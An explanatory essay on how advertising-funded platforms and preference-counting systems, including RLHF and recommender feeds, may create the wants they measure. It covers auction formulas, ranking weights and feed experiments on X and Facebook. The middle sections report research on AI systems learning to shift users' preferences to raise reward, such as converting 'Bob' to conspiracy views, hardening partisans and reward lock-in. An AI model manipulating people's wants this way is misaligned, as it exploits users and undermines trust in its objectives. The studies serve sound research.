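# Manufactured wants: how the attention economy shapes desire, and what that means for systems that count preferences

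## Preferences as a measure of value, and the trade in attention

A preference-based value system is any rule that ranks outcomes by how far they satisfy people's wants. Markets work roughly this way, as do the welfare measures economists use to compare policies, one school of moral philosophy, and much of the training of AI systems. The attention economy is the business of collecting people's attention and selling it, mostly to advertisers. An old objection to preference-based systems is that a seller may be able to create the very want it profits from satisfying, and the system will count that want like any other. Platforms that make their money from attention, and AI systems that can address each person separately, have strengthened this objection.

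### Why so many systems count wants

A preference, or want, is a person's disposition to favour one thing over another. Nobody can observe a disposition directly, so anyone counting wants has to rely on evidence. A revealed preference is a want inferred from what a person does, such as buying, clicking or watching. A stated preference is a want the person reports when asked. The two can conflict. A man who tells a survey that he would like to read more novels but spends his evenings on short videos has stated one preference and revealed another.

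Economists have mostly trusted revealed preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard theory of rational choice, in which a utility function gives every outcome a number and people act to maximize the expected number. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supports this theory by showing that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms of consistency (for instance, whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then some utility function represents them. In principle, an observer can then infer from a person's choices what they prefer and how strongly.

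Welfare economics, the study of whether policies leave people better off, builds on this. Under its least controversial test, the Pareto criterion, a change is an improvement if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers things as they were. Few real policies pass, so agencies more often add up what each affected person would pay to get the change or to prevent it. Suppose a town has one empty plot, and some residents want a library there while others want a football pitch. An official can compare what residents would pay for each without deciding whether reading is a better way to spend an afternoon than football.

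Counting preferences is appealing largely because it takes no side in disagreements about what makes a life good. Each person decides what is good for her. Counting preferences also means that a ministry or company does not have to grade other people's tastes, which it would probably do badly and might do to its own advantage.

Preference utilitarianism applies the idea to ethics. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham held that the right act is the one that produces the best balance of pleasure over pain. Preference utilitarians, among them the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher R. M. Hare, replaced pleasure with the satisfaction of preferences. On their view, a scholar who would rather finish a gruelling book than spend a year idle is better off finishing it, even if the idle year would have felt nicer.

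Using behaviour also has a practical attraction for AI. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that machines can access data on behaviour and that welfare economists have long studied how to use it, though it gives reliable information only about choices people actually face in life. The best-known application, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on direct comparisons, which are a form of stated preference. A language model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to fit a reward model, a second model that scores any answer, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

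Getting from picks to scores takes a theory of how people choose. The most common one in this field is Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write as

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that the person makes choice $c$, $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the utility she can expect from it, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows towards infinity, the probability that she picks the best option approaches 1. With two answers and $\beta = 1$, she picks the better answer about 73% of the time if its expected utility is one unit higher, and about 95% of the time if it is three units higher. Developers use the formula in reverse to infer utility from choices. If people pick the first answer 73 times in 100, the reward model should score it one unit higher.

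A similar assumption appears in work on recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what a user sees on a platform. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that many papers in that field treat recommendation as the problem of showing people whatever they are most likely to engage with, and presume that this is also what they find most rewarding. Under that assumption, a click counts as a revealed preference.

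All these methods start from wants that people already have. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) points out that current ways of fine-tuning language models on human preferences treat those preferences as if they were the same across people and fixed over time. That may be harmless for many purposes, but it is less obviously so when the party recording the clicks also earns money from them.

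### How attention is sold

Herbert Simon (1971) gave the classic description of the scarcity behind this trade in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. Information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared this to his neighbours' purchase of two rabbits for their daughter, which turned out to be a male and a female. As rabbits multiply, lettuce becomes scarce. Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient. In a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015), Simon describes asking friends to work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer usually alarmed them, but none cancelled their subscriptions.

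Simon concluded that a good information system for managers should absorb more information than it puts out, to save its users' attention. Companies funded by advertising instead sell that scarce attention. *Beyond the attention economy, towards an ecology of attending* (Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues, 2025) defines the attention economy as a system that treats human attention as a commodity. Users give a platform their attention in return for a service, and the platform sells access to that attention. Newspapers and broadcasters also sold access to their audiences, but they sold it in bulk, while online platforms auction individual views, one person at a time.

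Google's *The ad auction* follows a man named Jose who searches for "pizza delivery". The system first collects every ad whose keywords match the phrase closely enough and discards ineligible ones, such as ads aimed at another country. It then calculates an Ad Rank for each remaining ad. The rank depends partly on the bid, which is the most the advertiser will pay for a click. It also depends on the quality of the ad and the page it links to, how likely people are to click, and the context of the search, which according to Google includes Jose's location, his device and the time. Ads below a minimum rank drop out and the rest appear in order, so a high bidder can lose to a lower bidder with a better ad.

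A winning advertiser's price depends on the competition below it. In an example from Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, five advertisers have Ad Ranks of 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, and an ad needs at least 40 to appear above the search results, so two qualify. The advertiser with 80 pays just enough per click to beat the one with 50, who pays just enough to meet the minimum. If the minimum for a place below the results is 8, the ads with 30 and 10 go there, and the ad with 5 does not appear. The next search for pizza sets off a new auction. According to the writer Tim Hwang, quoted in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* (White, 2024), online advertising auctions take less than a tenth of a second from the request for bids to the delivery of the ad.

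Jose had typed his want into a box. Someone scrolling through Facebook or Instagram has usually asked for nothing in particular, so Meta, which owns both, has to predict what she might do. The advertiser chooses an objective, such as purchases, and the platform looks for people likely to oblige. When a space comes up in front of one of them, the ads aimed at her compete on a score that Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give as

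$$\text{Total value} = \text{advertiser bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is the chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants. In an invented example, a sofa shop bids $20 per purchase, the user has a 0.5% chance of buying, and the ad has a quality score of $0.02, for a total of $0.12. A shoe shop bids only $5, but the user has a 3% chance of buying and the ad has a quality score of $0.01, so its total is $0.16 and it wins with a bid a quarter the size of the sofa shop's. *Close Enough?* (2022) explains that this is a modified second-price auction, in which the winner pays only the lowest bid that would have won, here about $3.67. In practice, advertisers usually name a budget, and Meta's software bids for each user on their behalf without reporting the individual bids.

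Because the formula multiplies the bid by the action rate, doubling the user's chance of buying helps an ad as much as doubling the bid. The formula doesn't distinguish a purchase she had been planning for months from one she wanted only because of the ad.

In the third quarter of 2026, Meta earned $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue, or 97.6%, from advertising, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Q3 Revenue Rises 26% To USD 64.6 Billion* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned $82.0 billion of its $127.6 billion revenue, or 64%, from advertising, on the figures in ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Alphabet depends on advertising less than it did in 2020, when Hwang put Google's share at over 80%. Its advertising revenue still grew by 10.5% over the year, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%*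 (2026), while its cloud computing revenue doubled.

A platform can raise its advertising income by showing more ads or by charging more for each. Meta did both, showing 10% more ads than a year earlier at an average price 14% higher, and these increases account for nearly all of its growth (Meta, 2026). *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks on Google's ads rose 8% and the price per click rose 4%. A platform has more ad space to sell when people stay longer, and each space is worth more when they are more likely to act on an ad. Meta credits its spending on AI with extra advertising revenue "through stronger engagement, better recommendations, and more efficient monetization". Engagement means measured use, such as clicks, watch time, comments and shares, and the ranking formulas behind many feeds are designed to predict it. In its 2025 results, Meta listed its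 ability to maintain engagement among the risks to its business, along with its reliance on advertising.

### The argument against counting manufactured wants

A manufactured want is one that another party caused in order to profit from it, and that the person would not otherwise have had. If such wants exist in any number, they make trouble for every system that counts wants:

1. The system ranks outcomes by how far they satisfy people's wants.
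2. Parties who profit from wants can create or alter them.
3. Wants made in this way lack the standing that justified counting wants.
4. The system cannot tell them from other wants.
5. So the system pays for the making of wants, and its verdicts lose their justification as far as the making reaches.

Two women might buy the same pair of shoes for different reasons. One has worn out her old pair, while the other had no thought of shoes until a month of well-aimed ads made her want them. A shop's accounts show two identical sales, a welfare measure shows two people willing to pay the price, and a recommender system logs two clicks. The shoe company earns as much from the second woman as from the first, less the cost of the ads, so it has a reason to make more customers like her.

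Premise 3 is the argument's main moral claim. Counting wants was supposed to respect each person's own view of what is good, and to keep whoever runs the system from replacing that view with their own. According to the premise, counting a want that the seller produced serves neither purpose, since deferring to it amounts to deferring to the seller. Premises 2 and 4 are factual claims, and the size of the effects they describe matters because the conclusion holds only "as far as the making reaches". The damage therefore depends on how many wants are manufactured and how much weight they carry. If advertising accounts for one purchase in a thousand, a market measures value nearly as well as it would without advertising.

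All four premises have been challenged, though not always by people with this argument in mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept premise 1 as a description of the dominant practice in AI but reject the practice. They would have AI systems follow norms that suit the systems' social roles and that the people concerned have agreed on. White disputes premise 2, arguing that targeted advertising mostly fails and that people keep more control over their attention than its critics suppose. Premise 3 was at issue when the economist Friedrich Hayek replied to John Kenneth Galbraith, who had argued that industry creates the wants it then satisfies. On premise 4, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a 2019 proposal by Rohin Shah and others that AI systems learn people's biases alongside their preferences, which might let a system discount some choices. They also report a contrary result from Stuart Armstrong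 and Sören Mindermann, who found that even a system that favours simpler explanations cannot rule out, from behaviour alone, that people are acting to frustrate their own preferences.

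## How engagement-driven feeds can change what people want

Premise 2 of the argument holds that parties who profit from wants can create or alter them. Advertisers try to do this with messages, but a feed could do it just by selecting which of other people's posts, videos and songs a person sees. Over months, these make up much of what she knows she could want. Whether the feed's software has an incentive to change her wants depends on how it scores what it shows and how far ahead it optimizes.

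### From millions of posts to a few dozen

In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed the common design of large recommender systems from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They describe four stages, starting with moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or mark them to be ranked lower. Candidate selection then narrows possibly millions of items to about 500 that could plausibly interest the user. On a feed built around the accounts the user follows, these are mostly new posts from those accounts. On other feeds, a smaller version of the ranking model that needs less computation selects them. The ranking stage scores each candidate, and re-ranking adjusts the order so that, for example, one author or topic doesn't fill the screen. A separate system supplies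 the ads that appear between items.

The score comes from a formula that some platforms call a value model. Machine learning models trained on past behaviour predict how likely this user is to like, comment on or share an item, and how long she will look at it. The formula multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results, and subtracts penalties for signs of poor quality. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, prints the simplified version from Thorburn and colleagues:

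$$\begin{aligned}\text{Value} ={}& 1\cdot P(\text{like}) + 3\cdot P(\text{comment}) + 10\cdot P(\text{share}) + 4\cdot(\text{expected viewing time})\\ &- 6\cdot P(\text{fake account}) - 7\cdot P(\text{low-quality news}) - 10\cdot P(\text{clickbait})\end{aligned}$$

This example uses two invented posts, with viewing time measured in minutes. One is a friend's photo of her vegetable garden, and the other is a stranger's angry post about a parking ban.

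| Prediction | Weight | Garden photo | Parking row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Viewing time | 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| **Score** | | **1.46** | **1.78** |

The user is four times as likely to like the photo, but the parking row ranks above it, even after losing 1.32 points in penalties. If the company halved the weight on viewing time, the photo would rank first, with 0.86 points to 0.78. The ranking therefore depends as much on the weights, which the company picks, as on the predictions. According to Thorburn and colleagues, YouTube favours watch time, while TikTok favours time in the app and retention (whether users keep coming back). Google and LinkedIn have used software to search for the weights that best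 raise an overall measure such as retention.

In 2023, X, then called Twitter, released a formula that the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* describes as the first from any major social media platform. A like counted for half a retweet, while a reply that drew a response from the post's author counted for 75 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Social Media Today points out that X did not update the published code until January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who owns X, promised a new release every four weeks.

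The new feed relies far more on machine learning. xAI's *x algorithm*, the document accompanying the code, states that the engineers have removed every hand-built feature. A model based on Grok, the company's language model, now predicts how the user will react to each post, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those predictions. By May 2026, xAI had expanded the inputs to include the topics the user follows, her IP address and a history of what the feed had already shown her. *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, an outside reading of the code by codepointer, counts 18 predicted probabilities and one further measure. Four of the weights are negative, including the one on the probability that she blocks the author. Another outside reading, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, reports that a few thousand posts enter the process, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the user.

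This is close to the 2022 description, but with a bigger model making the predictions. As described, the score covers reactions to the current post and has no term for what the reader will want next month. That could mean that changing her wants doesn't raise the score, or that nobody is checking whether the feed changes them.

### When predicting a want starts to change it

A feed can change what someone picks without changing what she wants. Viewers choose a film in the top row of a screen partly because it is in the top row. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), a team from Netflix and several universities, therefore model viewers' choices with a term for the recommendation's effect that is separate from the film's appeal. The more serious possibility is that recommendations change what people want, so that next month's predictions come true because of what the feed showed this month.

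The usual mathematical model of a system that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the state of the world and takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the system receives a reward. The system's goal is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward over a number of steps called the horizon. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding such policies by trial and error. In the standard model, the reward function never changes. If the reward is a person's approval, this means assuming that her wants never change either.

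Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states of the world and $A$ the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, which cover anything that affects how she rates an action, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each combination of next world state and next cognitive state. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so an action can earn a rating and, by changing her cognitive state, also change how she rates later actions.

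Their main example has a man named Bob and a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He rates the two actions like this:

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, each from whatever state he is in at the time:

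$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $H$ is the horizon. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks maximize something very similar, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

Leaving Bob alone for all $H$ steps scores $10H$. Showing him conspiracies throughout scores −100 at the first step, while he still dislikes them, and 100 at each later step, for a total of $100(H-2)$. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but showing him conspiracies scores higher over three (100 to 30) and over thirty (2,800 to 300). So for any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert him. The original Bob would have scored the three-step plan at −300, because he objects to the material even if he would come to like it. But the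 total includes his rating only for the first step and uses the converted Bob's ratings for the rest.

This is an influence incentive, a feature of an objective that lets a system score higher by changing what a person wants. It doesn't depend on Bob's particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then maximizing real-time reward leads to the change once the horizon is long enough. The recurring gain eventually outweighs the one-time loss. For example, if the change loses 10,000 points and then adds one extra point per step, the system breaks even after 10,000 steps.

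A defender of real-time reward could accept all this and still argue that the system has made Bob better off, if the converted Bob really gets 100 points from each video. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument rests on two assumptions that philosophers dispute: that well-being is a sum of ratings over time, and that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other. Another objection is that Bob should have rated the first video far below −100, since he would lose his old outlook for the rest of the horizon. They reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings to match, and the two would go on outbidding each other forever. That reply seems too quick, because a person can sincerely think a lasting change is worse than a passing one without trying to outbid anybody. But real feeds don't collect such ratings. A feed records that Bob skipped a video, and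 the skip lowers its reward by the same amount however much he would have hated the effects of watching.

A second story in the paper's appendix has the same structure and rewards. Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has some energy, she rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would side with the trainer and against the conspiracy feed, but no rule based only on the rewards and transitions can distinguish the two cases. The model therefore supports premise 2, that influencing people can increase a system's reward, but it can't settle premise 3, that wants produced this way count for less.

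### Freezing the wants, or shortening the horizon

One fix is to measure Bob's wants once, at the start, and score everything by them. This works if he starts in his natural state. Over ten steps, leaving him alone scores 100 and showing him conspiracy content scores −1,000.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system measures his preferences, the best policy under the same objective is to keep him one by showing him more conspiracy theories. If he loses interest by chance, the best policy is to convert him back, because the score is still based on his original preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again every month might not free him, since he would still like conspiracy theories each time. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought,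 then keeps encouraging those patterns, though he would have come to question them later.

Freezing the wants doesn't even guarantee that the system will leave them alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him unhappy. A system that scores by his initial wants urges him into it. Once he is a poet he dislikes it, at −10 per step, and the system keeps encouraging him because the ambition he started with still sets the score. (The paper compares eight objectives in all and finds that each either invites bad influence or is too cautious to be much use.)

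The other lever is the horizon. There are two reasons to keep it short. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system that optimizes over two steps can't learn a plan that takes five. It also gives later gains time to make up for an early loss, as happened with Bob. But a longer horizon can also account for harms that a short one misses. Clickbait gets the next click but loses the user's trust, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will choose it every time, while one with a longer horizon may stop. Carroll and colleagues report that this was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The kind of influence a platform gets thus depends partly on the horizon it picks, and no horizon rules out all influence.

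### Two simulated feeds

An incentive matters only if ordinary training methods produce systems that act on it. Two groups have tested this on simulated users. Researchers can read these users' wants directly, which they cannot do with real people.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represented each simulated user's tastes as a direction and gave nearly all users the same starting direction. The users picked items by a version of the Boltzmann formula, but in two regions of taste they chose more reliably (a higher $\beta$), which made them easier to please. Their tastes also drifted towards whatever would be convenient given what they expected the feed to offer. The researchers then trained one recommender by reinforcement learning to maximize long-run engagement and another, a myopic one, to maximize engagement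 only at the current step.

The long-run system drove users away from their starting tastes and bunched them together in one region. The myopic system did the same to a lesser degree. Judged by the tastes users had at each moment, the long-run system did better, with a total engagement of 7.49 against 5.71 for the myopic system. The researchers then rescored the same choices by users' starting tastes, and the long-run system did worse, at −0.08 against 1.99. It also did worse by the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations, at −1.09 against 2.01. A company that tracked only engagement would have picked the long-run system without noticing a problem.

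As a remedy, the same group tried rewarding the system partly for choices that would have pleased users by those two other standards. The long-run system then scored 6.21 by the starting tastes and 4.57 by the random-feed tastes. Its ordinary engagement fell to 5.28, about 30% below its level without the correction and lower than the myopic system's. The researchers describe this as a slight loss, but a company that sells ads by the view would probably consider it more serious.

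Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a smaller simulation around political news. A recommender shows a user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Of the five types of user, the most left-wing starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Drawing on studies of polarization, the simulation assumes that each article from the opposing camp raises a partisan user's chance of clicking on her own camp's articles, up to 75%.

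The recommender learned a policy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed a left-wing user centrist and left-wing articles to infer her politics. In the second quarter it showed her mostly right-wing articles, which she seldom clicked. For the rest of the session it showed her left-wing articles, which she now wanted more. This can produce more clicks than showing her left-wing articles throughout. If her tastes never changed, 30 left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks on average. If the second phase raises her preference for left-wing articles to its maximum, the last 15 articles alone bring about 11. Right-wing users got the same policy with left and right swapped. Centrists, whose tastes the recommender could not shift, got what they already liked.

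Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They also found that a crude rival policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whatever had done best, earned similar rewards. This worries them more, because training repeatedly produced tampering even though a comparable alternative was available. It also suggests that tampering added little reward in this setting. The comparison is imperfect, though, because random recommendations will include some opposing articles and harden some users' views by accident.

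Both results come from simulations, not measurements of real people. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive to change users' preferences, and Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the hardening effect into their simulated users. The simulations show that systems trained with standard methods will learn to change what users want when doing so increases reward, even without being instructed to. Field experiments are needed to measure how large this effect is on actual platforms.

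### Influence that somebody chose and influence that nobody chose

Designers deliberately chose some features of feeds that predictably keep people there longer. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, and endless scroll loads more posts whenever she nears the bottom of the page. Both remove a point at which she would otherwise have had to decide whether to go on. It is less clear that these features change what people want. A woman who watches a fourth episode because it started by itself may want it no more than before, so autoplay may have changed her revealed preference without changing her actual preference. If she grows to like the habit, autoplay has changed her actual preference too.

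Nobody set out to produce the influence in the two simulations. The programmers wrote an objective that rewarded engagement, and the policy of hardening partisans emerged from training. Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a test that helps decide whether wants produced this way still count as manufactured. It compares the system with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations had no effect on what users later want. If the two would recommend different things, the real system's effect on a user's wants is part of the reason for what it shows her. When that is true and the platform earns money from the extra clicks, it seems fair to call the resulting wants manufactured, even if no employee could say whose wants had changed.

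Carroll and colleagues (2024) use a broader definition, under which an objective creates influence incentives if every optimal policy makes a person's wants develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. They point out that this covers pure side effects. For example, a system rewarded only for acting at random would qualify if random posts happened to shift people's tastes, even though profit wouldn't explain the shift. So evidence that people's wants change after they join a platform doesn't by itself establish premise 2, which is about profitable change.

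The weights in the value formula fall somewhere in between. A ranking model may predict only the user's response to the next post. But if software searches for the weights that bring the most users back next month, it could settle on weights that work partly by changing what people want, even though the model doesn't predict those changes and the engineers didn't intend them. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic.

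### Short horizons and users who click less

Many feeds don't plan ahead, which is the strongest reason to doubt that they do much of this on purpose or by training. Thorburn and colleagues describe models trained to predict a user's next response accurately, and X's published score is built from such predictions. A ranker of this kind would never convert Bob from his natural state, since the comparison over a single step is −100 against +10. It can still serve clickbait, and the myopic system in the 2022 simulation also shifted its users' tastes, though less far. Some platforms do plan further ahead. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that recommender systems were using reinforcement learning sharply more often, with notable work from YouTube and Meta.

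Users may also push back. In most models of feeds they click with some probability and drift wherever the content takes them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model a user who notices the drift and responds by clicking less. Her opinion $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and $x_0$ is the opinion she started with. If nobody else influences her, each click on an item with position $u$ moves her to

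$$x_k = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_{k-1} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,u$$

where $\alpha$ is the pull of her original opinion and $\beta$ (unrelated to the one in the Boltzmann formula) is the pull of her latest one. When she doesn't click, the last term drops out, the other two weights scale up to fill the gap, and she moves back towards $x_0$. Whenever she finds herself further from $x_0$ than some tolerance, she divides her chance of clicking by a fixed number.

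Suppose that $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.3$, that a user's opinion starts at 0, and that the feed always recommends content at 1. If she clicks on everything, her opinion ends up at about 0.43. Now suppose she tolerates a shift of 0.2 and halves her chance of clicking each time she exceeds it. One click moves her to 0.3, so she becomes half as likely to click again. If she skips the next item, she falls back to about 0.13. Every further click takes her past 0.2 and halves her chance of clicking again, so in the long run she almost stops clicking and her opinion returns to 0. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove a version of this for users in a social network, provided that the recommendations and the opinions of the user's friends are far enough from her starting opinion. They also find that resisting leaves her better off overall if she cares enough about keeping her opinions relative to the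 enjoyment she gives up. The platform earns from clicks, so it benefits when she doesn't resist.

This work is also theory and simulation, and it relies on some generous assumptions. The user remembers her original opinion, can tell how far she has moved from it, and recovers it once she stops clicking. Friends who keep clicking can still shift her opinion, because their opinions reach her outside the feed. She also keeps caring about her original opinion, however far she has drifted. Bob, once converted, no longer cares about his, so he would see no reason to click less.

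## Experiments on whether platforms change wants

The simulated users in the previous section changed their tastes because the researchers had programmed them to. To test whether real people's tastes also change, researchers have to alter the feeds of a randomly chosen group and compare that group with one whose feeds stay the same. The assignment has to be random because people who want different things also choose different feeds.

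### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The other, the default, used an algorithm that reordered those posts and added posts from accounts they didn't follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's cooperation. Through the polling firm YouGov, they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, asked which feed they used, and then randomly assigned each person to one of the two. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on their assigned feed. After about seven weeks, 4,965 of them completed a second survey.

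This amounted to two experiments. Of the 4,965 people, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed, and about half of these switched the algorithm on. The other 3,759 had started on the algorithmic feed, and about half of these switched it off. The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with people who did not switch.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
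|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

Every effect in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. But the estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for policy priorities, which covered issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. With this many questions, some answers could also change by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and switching it off moved it by a statistically insignificant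 0.02.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with, or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other (affective polarization). Democrats' opinions hardly changed. Most of the change came from Republicans and independents, although the sample is too small to be certain about subgroups.

Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, one algorithmic and one chronological. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological feed. Political activists' posts were also more common in the algorithmic feed (27.3%, compared with 21.5%), while news organizations' posts were less common (11.3%, compared with 26.7%).

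People who switched the algorithm on also began following some of the conservative activists it showed them. X keeps showing users the accounts they follow whichever feed they choose. As a result, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds became 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Gauthier and colleagues argue that switching the algorithm off did nothing partly because users had already followed accounts they found through it.

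If that explanation is right, part of the lasting effect comes from a list stored on X's computers. Nobody cleared these lists, and participants answered the second survey while still on their assigned feeds, so it isn't clear whether their opinions would have lasted without continued exposure. The two groups may also have differed from the start. Choosing the chronological feed took some effort, and those who had done so were older, better educated and more interested in news. The results held after adjusting for these differences, but Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control.

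Policy priorities are fairly close to wants, since they concern what a person would like the government to work on first. But someone who reads more posts about crime may give it a higher priority only because she now believes it is rising, while caring about safety as much as before. The profit motive in premise 2 is even harder to establish. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when people switched the algorithm on, so X probably gained, but the experiment doesn't show that the changed opinions produced the extra engagement. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests that the changes in opinion may be a by-product of ranking posts for attention. If so, they would resemble the side effects that Carroll and colleagues describe more than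 the tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

The experiment covers one summer on one platform, and X has since replaced the algorithm. Even the effect on engagement may vary over time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports a simulation in which a chronological feed lowered retweets by 1.5 per user on average but raised engagement in about a third of the months.

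### The null result on Facebook and Instagram

Three years earlier, a much larger experiment had found no political effect. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The researchers switched a random part of each group from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and it could not censor the findings.

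The chronological feed greatly reduced the time people spent on both platforms. It showed them more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, it also showed them less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Their political knowledge, positions on issues and feelings about the parties did not change detectably. Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* adds that the Facebook users became less likely to like a political post or mention a candidate, but no less likely to sign a petition or attend a rally.

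Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when people who are used to a feed algorithm lose it, so their result doesn't show that feed algorithms have little effect on political opinions. Removing the algorithm on X had no effect either. The two results are consistent if an algorithm has most of its effect early on, by introducing people to accounts and ideas that stay with them. Nobody has tested this on Facebook by switching the algorithm on for people who had never had it.

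The platforms may also differ. People go to X for politics more than they go to other social media, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects of its algorithm depend on its owner's preferences. The choice of questions matters too. Both teams measured affective polarization and neither found an effect on it, while the changes on X were in opinions about current events, which are probably less settled.

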